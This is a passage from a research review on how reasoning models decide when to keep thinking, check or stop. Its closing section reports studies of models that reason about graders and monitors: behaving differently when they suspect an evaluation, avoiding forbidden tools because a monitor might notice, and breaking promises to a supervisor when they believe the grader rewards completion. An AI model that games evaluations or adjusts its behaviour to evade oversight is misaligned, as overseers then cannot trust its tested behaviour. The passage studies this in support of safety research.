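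As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments show that a confidence signal can control backtracking, but not that it normally does. Without steering, the strength of the signal correlated with whether the model stopped at a proposal in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64), but not in the distilled model (0.00). It correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three. The models also sometimes gave up without being confident, writing that they had spent a long time and would settle for their current answer. This could be a response to the amount of thinking they had already done, or simply a phrase that tends to appear late in long traces.

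### An estimate of being on the right track

A model has to reach an answer before it can use its confidence in that answer. Judging its progress earlier would give it a better basis for choosing its next step. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a judgement in Qwen3-8B. They defined value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goal.

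The researchers built their direction from a guessing game. The player must rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Another language model wrote 300 of these games, with the player discovering the rule at a chosen point. The researchers ran the first paragraph after the discovery through Qwen3-8B and subtracted the average activation before the player satisfied the rule from the average after it. On games with 25 new rules, a token from after that point scored higher along the direction than one from before it more than 95% of the time.

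The direction carried over to mathematics. Activation along it was higher when Qwen3-8B believed its answer was correct, and dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Raising the activation reduced backtracking and lowering it increased backtracking, much as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In programming tasks, higher value produced shorter programs with fewer comments. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model has a general estimate of whether it is likely to succeed.

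Some of their other results suggest that the signal only loosely tracks success. They found higher value for correct programs than for altered versions, but the difference was larger when they had shortened the variable names to single letters than when they had introduced a bug. Shortening the names makes code harder to read but doesn't stop it working, so the signal may partly reflect how familiar the code looks.

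Preference training could also shift the signal for no good reason. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick a certain word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The chosen word then had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When they told 20 of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. A variable's name doesn't affect whether a program works, so these models had become more confident without being more likely to succeed.

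The direction may not control reasoning in every model either. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) rebuilt it in a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Steering along it had almost no effect on how long the model reasoned, with a correlation of 0.09 between steering strength and reasoning length. The paper also built a different direction by comparing activations before and after the model's probability for the correct answer became high and stayed there. In the same test, that direction had a correlation of −0.60, and −0.82 at a later layer.

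This "halt vector" and the replicated value axis each separated their own before-and-after positions about equally well, but only adding the halt vector changed the point at which the model stopped. As Jayabahu and Adeleke note, the halt vector separates late positions in a trace from early ones, so adding it pushes the model towards what it does at the end of a trace, which is to stop. The effect therefore doesn't show that the vector represents a judgement that further thought is pointless.

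They also found that the model's confidence, as estimated by one probe, levelled off after about 1,650 tokens in a typical attempt, but the same attempts ran to about 3,700. The probe may have placed that point too early, since such probes can respond to the expected format of an answer. If the gap is real, the model doesn't simply stop once its confidence is high enough.

### Doubt is not the value of a check

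As with plans in Sokoban, even a perfect estimate of success would not tell a model whether to think further. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the model's answer is correct with probability *c*, and a check finds and repairs an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. If checking never spoils a correct answer, its value of computation (VOC), assuming the model stops afterwards, is

(1 − *c*) × *d* − cost.

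Suppose each check carries a penalty of 0.05, and let *d* be the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer. A model that is 60% sure of a date can do little except try to recall it again, so *d* might be 0.05. The value of computation (VOC) is then 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the model should stop. A model that is 90% sure of the solution to an equation can substitute it back in, so *d* might be 0.9. The VOC is then 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.04, and the model should check. A model that checked only when its confidence was low would get both cases wrong, because it would check the date and skip the equation.

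The confidence direction and the value axis correspond at best to *c*. Neither study tested whether the models also represent *d*, or whether they combine *c* and *d* with a cost. This would be hard to tell on ordinary problems, because checks are often useful when confidence is low.

To distinguish a model that reacts only to doubt from one that estimates the VOC, researchers could keep the question and proposed answer the same and change only how useful a check would be. For example, they could give the model an unfamiliar checking procedure and state in the prompt that it catches either 90% or 5% of errors. They would first confirm that the model's stated and internal confidence in its answer is the same in both conditions. If the model reacts only to doubt, it should start the check equally often in both, whereas if it estimates the VOC, it should start the check more often when the procedure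 is reliable. That difference should shrink as the answer becomes more certain or the check becomes longer.

A model could pass this test by following a cue such as the word "reliable", so the researchers would also need to examine its activations. They could compute a direction from the difference in activations between the two conditions, then add it to the model's activations on new problems with other kinds of checks. If the direction represents how useful a check would be, adding it should make the model check more often without lowering its confidence, and should make it favour the more useful of two available checks. If the direction promoted every check equally, it would represent only a general tendency to check. The commitment direction changes backtracking with little effect on confidence, but the words it promotes suggest that it also represents a general tendency.

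### Holding a thought in mind

To choose thoughts by their worth, a model must also be able to represent a thought before carrying it out. A team at Anthropic studied something close to this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for concepts that a model is ready to talk about, whether or not it ever mentions them.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation *h* in the middle of the network would affect the final layer at the current and later tokens. Averaging this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts gives a matrix

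*J* = E[∂*h* final / ∂*h*].

Applying *J* to an activation and then converting the result into words in the model's usual way produces a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. The team uses the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these words describe.

The lens detected a kind of progress estimate. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the J-space contained "halfway" and then "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the response. Researchers could replace "halfway" with "done" mid-count to test whether this marker helps determine when the model stops. Progress through a count is much easier to judge than progress towards a proof.

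Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes experiments in which Claude controlled its own J-space. The researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and its J-space contained "orange" and "fruits". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Claude's control was imperfect. A concept it had been told not to think about was weaker than one it had been told to think about, but much stronger than one nobody had mentioned. Words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared when it failed.

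These silent thoughts affect later reasoning. To complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude must first identify the animal, and "spider" appears in its J-space. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space at every token, Claude remained fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

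Claude can therefore hold a thought without writing it, use it in later steps and bring it up on request. These abilities are necessary for explicit metareasoning but not sufficient. In these experiments the instructions determined what Claude should think about, and a learned response to phrases like "concentrate on" could explain how it followed them. The words "damn" and "failure" are closer to metareasoning, since they seem to be assessments of how the model's own thinking went. An explicit metareasoner would also have to assess thoughts it hasn't had yet. To look for this with the lens, researchers could give a model two approaches to a problem and see whether both appear in the J-space before it chooses, along with some judgement of how promising each one is. They could then swap the judgements and see whether the choice changes.

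### Search without written reasoning

Some models do all of their extra thinking in their activations. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces each word. Its designers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can convert its activations after any pass into the answer it would have produced if it had stopped there.

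Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 260 multiple-choice questions with 30 passes each. The model usually began with its probability spread over the four options and then moved towards one of them. In 32% of cases it later reversed itself. Cui and Ye defined a reversal as favouring one option for at least three passes and then finishing with another that it had also favoured for at least three. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

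In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a 25% chance of picking any one of four options. Since their breakdown includes only the three wrong answers, 33% is a fairer baseline, but 72% is still far above it. The new choice was correct in 52% of reversals. Accuracy was 34% higher with a reversal than without one, though the questions that lead to reversals may differ in other ways.

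Cui and Ye also replaced the wrong options with implausible ones. The model's probabilities kept changing for 54% more passes with the original options than with the implausible ones. They interpret this as a search that adapts to difficulty. However, they ran all 30 passes every time, so the result does not show the model choosing how long to think. Any process that gradually weighs evidence will take longer to settle when the options are closer together.

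The reversals also don't require the model to decide to check its work. Early passes may favour whatever resembles the question, and later passes may add slower associations that outweigh it. Cui and Ye describe the model as noticing its mistakes, but they did not look for an error-detection signal or edit the activations to see what causes a reversal. Their results show that a model can reverse an earlier choice partway through a computation without writing anything like "wait".

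### Whether a written plan causes the next step

A model that writes "I should check the base case" and then checks it may do so because it wrote the remark, or the check may already have been determined before the remark was written. The remark can affect the next step because the network uses all the text so far to compute each token. But the activations that produced the remark also remain available to later tokens, so they could lead to the check even if the text of the remark had no effect.

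Claude can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. When it writes a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word appears in its J-space at the start of the line, and Anthropic found that swapping that word for another changes the whole line. For longer reasoning, Hu and colleagues cite a study by Bogdan and colleagues in which the sentences that most influenced the final answer were those that made plans or managed uncertainty. This suggests that written plans matter, though a sentence can influence the answer without controlling the next step.

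Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of influence directly. At proposals where the model had been about to backtrack, they rewrote the proposal to sound confident, added a confident sentence after it, or left the text alone and added the confidence direction at the proposal's last token. The table shows how much each intervention changed the probability, in percentage points, that the next word would be a backtracking word.

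| Intervention | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the proposal confidently | +1.0 | +0.9 | −6.2 |
| Adding a confident sentence | −2.7 | −13.9 | −31.0 |
| Adding the confidence direction | −47.9 | −70.3 | −70.8 |

So a confident tone did little to prevent a check that was about to happen, while changing the activations usually prevented it. Written doubt had a larger effect than a confident tone. Rewriting final proposals to hedge raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. The models had been about to stop, and the researchers had written the hedges themselves, so the text clearly caused the next step.

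The results were different for how often the model finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens. Adding a confident sentence raised this rate by 16 to 44 points, more than the confidence direction did. But a neutral sentence that repeated the answer raised it by 6 to 24 points, so much of the effect came from the repetition. Models often repeat an answer when they are about to finish, and they may have learned to treat a repeated answer as a sign that they are almost done. If so, the model's own text acts as a cue in its learned thinking policy.

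Cheng and colleagues changed how sure a sentence sounded but left the step it proposed the same. Researchers could instead change the step, replacing "base case" with "inductive step" in the remark about the base case and leaving everything before it unchanged. If the model then checks the inductive step, the remark directs its reasoning, but if it still checks the base case, the remark only accompanies a choice made earlier. Researchers could also keep the original words and change the plan in the activations, as Anthropic did with rhymes. Both edits might change what the model does next, because the activations could determine which plan the model writes down and the written plan could then keep it following that plan for many tokens.

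## Whether reasoning models think where it pays

Researchers can test whether a model's checks are worth making without knowing which internal signal triggers them. They can make the model answer directly in one run and go back over its work in another, then compare both results with what it does by default.

### The wrong kind of reasoning

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) examines when distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 backtrack and whether it helps. The models had to name the capitals of countries, which takes only recall, and do sums in unfamiliar number systems such as base 7, where ordinary arithmetic habits mislead. By default, they tended to do the opposite of what would help. They usually backtracked at length over capitals, although they did better with short, direct reasoning. They mostly went straight through the sums, although backtracking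 improved their performance by up to 60%.

The researchers switched between the two kinds of reasoning by choosing the first word of the trace. "Okay" led to backtracking and "To" led to direct reasoning. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter model went through the columns once and answered 116. When its trace began with "Okay", it also converted the numbers to base 10 and back, and both methods gave the correct answer, 146. A smaller model named Athens as the capital of Greece when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", it gave Athens first, then raised Thessaloniki as a possibility and settled on that. On four mathematics benchmarks, changing only the opening changed response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

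The two sets of questions resemble the date and the equation in the previous section. A model that estimated how much a check would help would check the sum and skip the capital. These models seem to rely on a learned cue instead, since the word "Okay" carries no information about either question.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to training data. The distilled models imitated some solutions that ran straight through and others that backtracked, and nothing in the solutions explained why one kind suited a problem better. They tested this explanation on small models that had to calculate a variable at the end of one of two chains of equations. The training solutions started down the correct chain but included no reason for choosing it. The models became highly confident in their choice of chain, whether or not it was correct, and reordering the equations could change the choice.

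In another version, each solution listed the variables that the target depended on before choosing the chain. A model with half a billion parameters then found the answer on its first attempt 93% of the time and almost always within eight attempts. A network can therefore learn to choose between lines of reasoning when its training examples include the computation that the choice depends on.

### People and models on hard problems

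Reasoning models do adapt to difficulty in one respect. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models tend to produce longer reasoning traces on problems that take people longer. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, argues that this correlation could hide a difference between registering difficulty (responding differently to harder problems) and allocating effort (deciding how much more work to do once a problem turns out to be hard). For example, two thinkers could agree about which problems are hard, but one might abandon hopeless attempts while the other keeps going.

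To separate the two, Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The data covered six open-weight reasoning models and three tasks: puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, short questions about physical and social situations, and true-or-false questions about relations between things. The table converts Wang's estimates from a logarithmic scale to percentages.

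| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Everyday situations | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relations | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The grid puzzles provide the clearest evidence. The human difference for everyday situations was not statistically significant, and each model made only five to eight errors on the relations task. When Wang analysed people and models together on the relations problems they shared, the result for models reversed, and failed attempts were longer.

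Some people who failed the grid puzzles had evidently given up early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Accounting for the number of edits roughly halved the difference between successful and failed attempts. Compared with successful model traces of the same length, failed traces contained more expressions of doubt on the grid puzzles and more repetition on the relations task.

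These results don't show that people allocate effort well and models badly. Someone who gives up early may have judged the puzzle hopeless or may just have lost interest. A person or model that stops once it finds a convincing answer will tend to spend longer on the problems it fails, because it keeps going when it hasn't found one. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the data compare different models on the same problem and can't show when any one model gives up.

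Wang also points out that a model's learned objective may place a different value on further work than a user would. If training rewarded long responses for reasons unrelated to correctness, as the length bias in GRPO can, a model could keep writing even after it no longer predicted a better answer. This would be a sensible use of effort under the learned objective, but not under the user's. Wang proposes measuring the effect of the extra work by randomly assigning a model different token limits on the same problems and comparing its success rates.

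### Reasoning past the answer

Models often keep reasoning after they reach the correct answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the first step containing the correct answer in solutions to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. All three models tested continued past that step in more than half of cases. In one example, a model had the answer after about 500 tokens and wrote another 452. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, asked the model Qwen3-4B for an answer at many points along its recorded traces. In 87.8% of traces, it reached a correct answer early and never changed it. Half of these answers appeared within about the first fifth of the trace.

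These measurements rely on hindsight, which the model doesn't have while it is reasoning. But Huang and colleagues argue that models "implicitly know" when to stop, and that the usual way of generating text obscures this. They tested a search that extends several candidate traces in parallel and keeps those whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84% with ordinary sampling and averaged 3,419 tokens. With a search over four candidates, it scored 92%, and the responses the search kept averaged 2,609 tokens. When the marker that ends reasoning was among the options for extending a trace, it tended to be the model's top choice.

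The experiment shows that the model can produce short, accurate traces and assigns them high probability, but not that it judges whether more thinking is worthwhile. Text can have a high average probability because each step is routine, and routine solutions tend to be short and correct.

Brown and colleagues tested more directly whether a model is more likely to stop once its answer has settled. They compared pairs of points at the same token count, one where the answer was correct and stayed correct, and one where it was wrong or later became wrong. Qwen3-4B's probability of ending its reasoning was higher at the settled point in only 50.7% of pairs, about chance. Its activations might still encode whether the answer has settled, but this model apparently wasn't using that information to stop.

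### When accuracy falls but answers improve

If long reasoning often led models to abandon correct answers, stopping earlier would help even if tokens were free. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare the chance that the model's current answer is correct with the chance that its final answer will be correct if it continues. The value of continuing is

P(final answer correct) − P(current answer correct) − λ × (expected number of further tokens),

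where λ is the penalty per token. A forecast of final success is not enough to decide. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping helps the first attempt and hurts the second.

The researchers found 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer, and generated four new continuations from each. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. This small drop reflects only the harm from continuing, since an answer that is already correct can't improve. The model can't reliably identify which of its answers are correct, and continuing from a wrong answer can only help.

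Further reasoning can also help the model recover from a wrong answer. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a remark claiming to have found an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was correct 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost the same as without the remark.

Other studies have reported that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this decline to a selection effect. Suppose ten attempts are still running after 2,000 tokens, and seven of them have the correct answer, so accuracy is 70%. By 3,000 tokens, five attempts have finished, all correctly. Of the five still running, two had the correct answer at 2,000 tokens and a third has since reached it. Accuracy among running attempts is now 60%, a fall of 10 points, even though no answer got worse and one got better.

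Average accuracy fell 10 points, from 70% to 60%. Dropping the five successful attempts from the average lowered it 30 points, to 40%, and the five that continued then improved by 20 points, to 60%.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among the attempts still running fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts that continued improved by 20.0 points, but the loss of finished attempts from the group lowered its accuracy by 24.4 points. The estimated effect of continuing was positive in all 11 combinations of model and setting they tested, although the uncertainty range for one included zero. Most of the models were small, and all the problems were mathematical.

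An ideal stopping rule that knew the correct answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 points for the larger one, while using 39% fewer tokens. So in these models the extra reasoning is mostly redundant and rarely harmful. How much of it is worthwhile depends on the penalty for tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 20 points over four stretches of 512 tokens, an average of 5 points per stretch. If a correct answer is worth 1, another stretch is worthwhile on average when its penalty is below 0.05.

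### Training a model to stop

The method in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, an early attempt to add a penalty for tokens to training, scores a chain of reasoning *z* for a question *x* with correct answer *y* as

log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*),

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer. Suppose that probability is 0.2 without reasoning, and γ is 0.005. A chain of 100 tokens that raises it to 0.8 scores 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89. A chain of 200 tokens that raises it to 0.9 scores 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50, so training favours the shorter one.

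An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens of reasoning. With STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning chain leading to the correct answer, it scored 61.9% with 215 tokens. The new method also widened the difference in reasoning length between questions the model could answer without reasoning and those it could not, so the model learned to adapt its reasoning to the question as well as shorten it.

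The score resembles the value of computation (VOC), but the trained model can't calculate the score when it answers a question, because doing so requires the correct answer. The result is still a learned thinking policy, unless the model develops its own estimate.

Brown and colleagues developed Settle, a method that trains the stopping decision directly. They recorded 1,000 traces and asked the model for an answer at up to 40 points in each. An answer counts as stable if it agrees with every later answer in the trace. In one trace, the model first reached the correct answer, 107, after 1,235 tokens, later changed it to 106, and then returned to 107. Settle labels the answer as stable only from 1,573 tokens onwards.

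Let *p* be the probability that the model ends its reasoning at a labelled point, and let *s* be 1 if the answer there is stable and 0 if it isn't. Training minimizes the sum over these points of

−*w* × *s* × log *p* − (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*),

which raises *p* where the answer is stable and lowers it elsewhere. A larger *w* makes the model stop sooner. A further penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones. The labels don't require the correct answer, so the model also learns to stop at a wrong answer that it would not have changed.

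On MATH-500, Settle reduced Qwen3-4B's average response from 4,829 to 2,904 tokens, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens gave only 87.7% accuracy at an average of 3,115 tokens. Settle therefore shortened reasoning mainly where doing so did little harm to accuracy. In the test with matched pairs of points, the trained model was more likely to stop at the settled point than at the other point in 80.7% of pairs. Settle saved 13% of tokens on graduate-level science questions, with no loss of accuracy, and 49% on the Minerva problem set, where accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points.

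Settle comes closer to explicit metareasoning, because its probability of stopping partly predicts whether further thought would change the answer. But it doesn't account for whether a change would be an improvement, and neither does the halting head that Salla and Stepputtis trained to predict whether the action would change. Settle also has no input for the value of a correct answer or the penalty for tokens, so it can't adjust when either changes.

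Settle also doesn't teach the model which line of reasoning to try next. The results are consistent with a learned thinking policy that has a better cue for when to stop. Brown and colleagues suggest intervening on the stopping score to test what it contributes.

### Changing the stakes

The strongest behavioural evidence would come from the stakes, cost and goal-change tests, but few researchers have run them on reasoning models. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, ran the best test of stakes. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a stated number of points for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models saw all the questions at once and could answer them in any order or skip some.

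Suppose a model has a budget of 10,000 tokens. The first question is worth 2 points and takes 8,000 tokens, while the next two are each worth 12 points and take 5,000 tokens. If the model works in order, it scores 2 points and runs out of tokens during the second question, whereas skipping the first question would earn it 24. A real model is given the point values but has to estimate the token counts.

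In one version, Fan and colleagues assigned each question between 1 and 15 points at random. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens a model spent on it was 0.00 in exams of 5 questions, 0.04 in exams of 10 and 0.11 in exams of 20. Position mattered much more. In exams of 20 questions where every question was worth the same, the correlation between position and tokens was −0.48, so models tended to spend fewer tokens on later questions. On average, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions in these exams. Telling models to plan their use of the budget spread their effort over more questions, but didn't direct it to the ones worth more points.

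The order in which models worked was also almost unrelated to points. Not knowing how many tokens it has used wouldn't explain this, because a model doesn't need to count tokens to start with the most valuable questions. This is a fairly clear failure of the stakes test, at least for these models, which included two versions of DeepSeek-V4 but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The models' response to difficulty is harder to interpret. They used more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in the shortest exams to 0.11 in the longest. Fan and colleagues conclude that models simply keep going once they start a hard question, and can do so less often when the budget is tight. But a good test-taker would also spend less time on hard questions when time is short, so this decline alone isn't a sign of poor allocation.

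Other experiments offer models a reward for success. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues promised 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles, and found no detectable effect on accuracy. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small changes in a 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't produce reasoning traces. Its average response went from 452 tokens to 440 when the prompt offered money and to 470 when it threatened a loss. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a model writes a report or a translation, and a sponsor promises to fund an outcome if experts judge the model's work the best. The study reports a gap between how much models value outcomes and how they behave.

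These results are weaker evidence about metareasoning than the exams. A model has no use for money, so it may have no reason to work harder for it. In Fan and colleagues' exams, the prompt made the total score the goal, and the points determined how much each question contributed to it. These results also rely on accuracy and quality, which measure thinking only indirectly, especially when some tasks are so easy that nearly every answer is correct.

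### Changing the price of thinking

Some models do respond to time pressure. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a game called BombRush in which several models wrote fewer tokens as the remaining time ran down. Chess players pass a similar test of time pressure, and this one has the same weakness, because a model could have learned from text that people in a hurry are brief. Models also wrote more in the harder scenarios, even though these gave them less time, so the game doesn't fully separate urgency from difficulty.

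Stating a limit on reasoning is another way to change a model's incentive to keep it short. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 does not reliably keep to a token budget in its prompt. The researchers then trained a model on an arithmetic game with an extra penalty for missing the budget. It learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the budget, but was less accurate than a model trained without the penalty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting of two models did not affect how closely their token counts followed the time people need for different problems. Both studies concern how much a model writes, and a model can learn to match a budget or a setting without considering which thoughts to drop.

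No published experiment appears to have given a reasoning model an explicit penalty per token and varied it while keeping the question the same. Researchers could tell a model that a correct answer earns 1 point and that every 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.01 points in one version and 0.2 in another. A model that estimates the VOC should write less when the penalty is higher, and it should first drop the checks least likely to correct an error. If it shortened every kind of reasoning equally, it would more likely be responding to a general cue for brevity. The researchers should also describe the penalty in several unfamiliar ways, in case the model has learned to respond to certain words.

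A clean test of changed goals also seems to be missing. Researchers could give a model the same long multiplication twice, asking once for the exact product and once for only the last digit, which most of the calculation doesn't affect. As in any goal-change test, the goals should be unfamiliar, and the model should have clearly registered them. A model that chooses thoughts for their value to the current goal should skip the steps that can't affect its answer, while one that follows a fixed routine should do the whole multiplication.

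## Models that reason about how they will be scored

Some reasoning models spend part of their thinking on how their work will be scored, even when the prompt never raises the subject. For example, a model with a programming task may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. This could be useful, because the answer might change what the model writes. It could also be a habit from training, where coding tasks often ended in tests.

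### The rise during training

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research measured such thoughts in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They had noticed that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 occasionally wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. To find the source of the remarks, they examined checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the rate at which o3 showed awareness of being in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during this period.

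OpenAI gave more detail in a 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The measure covers only awareness that the model stated in its reasoning trace. This stretch of training included no alignment environments, so the model had not practised on anything like these tests. On capabilities evaluations, the rate stayed at zero. Training seems to have made the model more inclined to raise the question of whether it was being evaluated, but the model got no significantly better at telling evaluations from real use when researchers asked it directly.

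The post also tracks metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that avoids a forbidden tool because a monitor might notice is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. According to a monitor that read the reasoning traces, metagaming increased on both alignment and capabilities evaluations. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

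If every token in an attempt gets the same credit, training should on average neither strengthen nor weaken a thought that makes no difference to success. The increase in thoughts about graders therefore suggests that they helped, or that they accompanied something that did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that the thoughts themselves helped. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training, and steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

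### A habit or an inquiry

A model may keep thinking about graders out of habit, in contexts that resemble those where such thoughts accompanied reward. Training could strengthen these thoughts without making a high score the model's aim, which would extend Turner's argument about reward to thoughts about the grader.

Alternatively, the model may reason about the grader because doing so serves its current aim. That aim could be a high score for its own sake, or something a high score helps it achieve, such as avoiding further modification. It could even be to help the user, just as a programmer has an honest reason to ask what a client's acceptance tests check.

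Finding out how it will be scored helps a model only if the answer could change its choice. Suppose a model is trying to maximize its score and assigns a 70% probability to a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and 30% to one that rewards admitting failure. If a rewarded choice scores 1, finishing the task has an expected score of 0.7. If the model could find out which grader it faces, its expected score would be 1, so the answer is worth up to 0.3, minus the effort of getting it. The model gains nothing by investigating if both graders would reward the same response or if it can't discover which one it faces.

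The two explanations therefore make different predictions.

| Situation | If the thoughts are a habit | If the model is pursuing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every plausible grader would reward the same response | They continue wherever the usual cues are present | They become rare |
| The grader matters, but the model can't learn more about it or use what it learns | They continue | They stop once the model recognises this |
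| The task is unfamiliar and the grader matters | They appear if the task resembles training | They appear even without familiar cues |

### Changing whether the evaluation matters

The closest test of the first prediction uses questions that the model knows are an evaluation. In the default version, scoring above a threshold blocks the model's deployment, while in the other version, scoring below that threshold does. OpenAI tried many definitions of evaluation awareness and found that it increased significantly over training only in the default version.

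Both versions mention an evaluation, so a habit triggered by that word alone should have grown in both. The result fits the second explanation better. A model can answer as well as possible when only low scores block deployment, but when high scores block it, answering well conflicts with being deployed, so considering what the evaluators want becomes useful. However, a more specific habit, triggered by warnings that success will have bad consequences, could produce the same pattern.

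Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. But the deployed version of o3 did it in 58.3% of attempts at an impossible coding task. This could be because a model pursuing a score has less reason to think about graders in ordinary conversations, or because metagaming is a habit whose cues are rare there. The samples come from different models and tasks, so comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

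Another result is easier to explain as a habit. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. Over training, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered a wider range of things that might earn reward. But it took the misaligned action about as often at the end of training as at the start. The extra thoughts may have had little value if they rarely changed its decision. However, changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the overall rate, and a thought that only confirms a decision can still be useful.

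### Changing what the model believes about the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers used documents rather than stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model may recognise such a statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

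The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the copies had no examples of model behaviour to imitate. The researchers included a second party because a model that learns only about the grader's preference may assume that users or developers share it. Following the grader would then look the same as trying to be helpful.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that required it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

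| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the rate before any of this fine-tuning. That would make sense if the model had already assumed the grader wanted the task completed. The late checkpoint also responded more strongly than the early one in the scenario about falsifying records.

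Højmark and colleagues had first run this kind of experiment on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If *R* is the rate at which a model uses a style, they measured

gap = logit *R*(grader prefers the style, other party opposes it) − logit *R*(grader opposes it, other party prefers it),

where logit *p* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This scale prevents rates near 0% or 100% from hiding a strong response. On the same scale, the gap in promise-breaking is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

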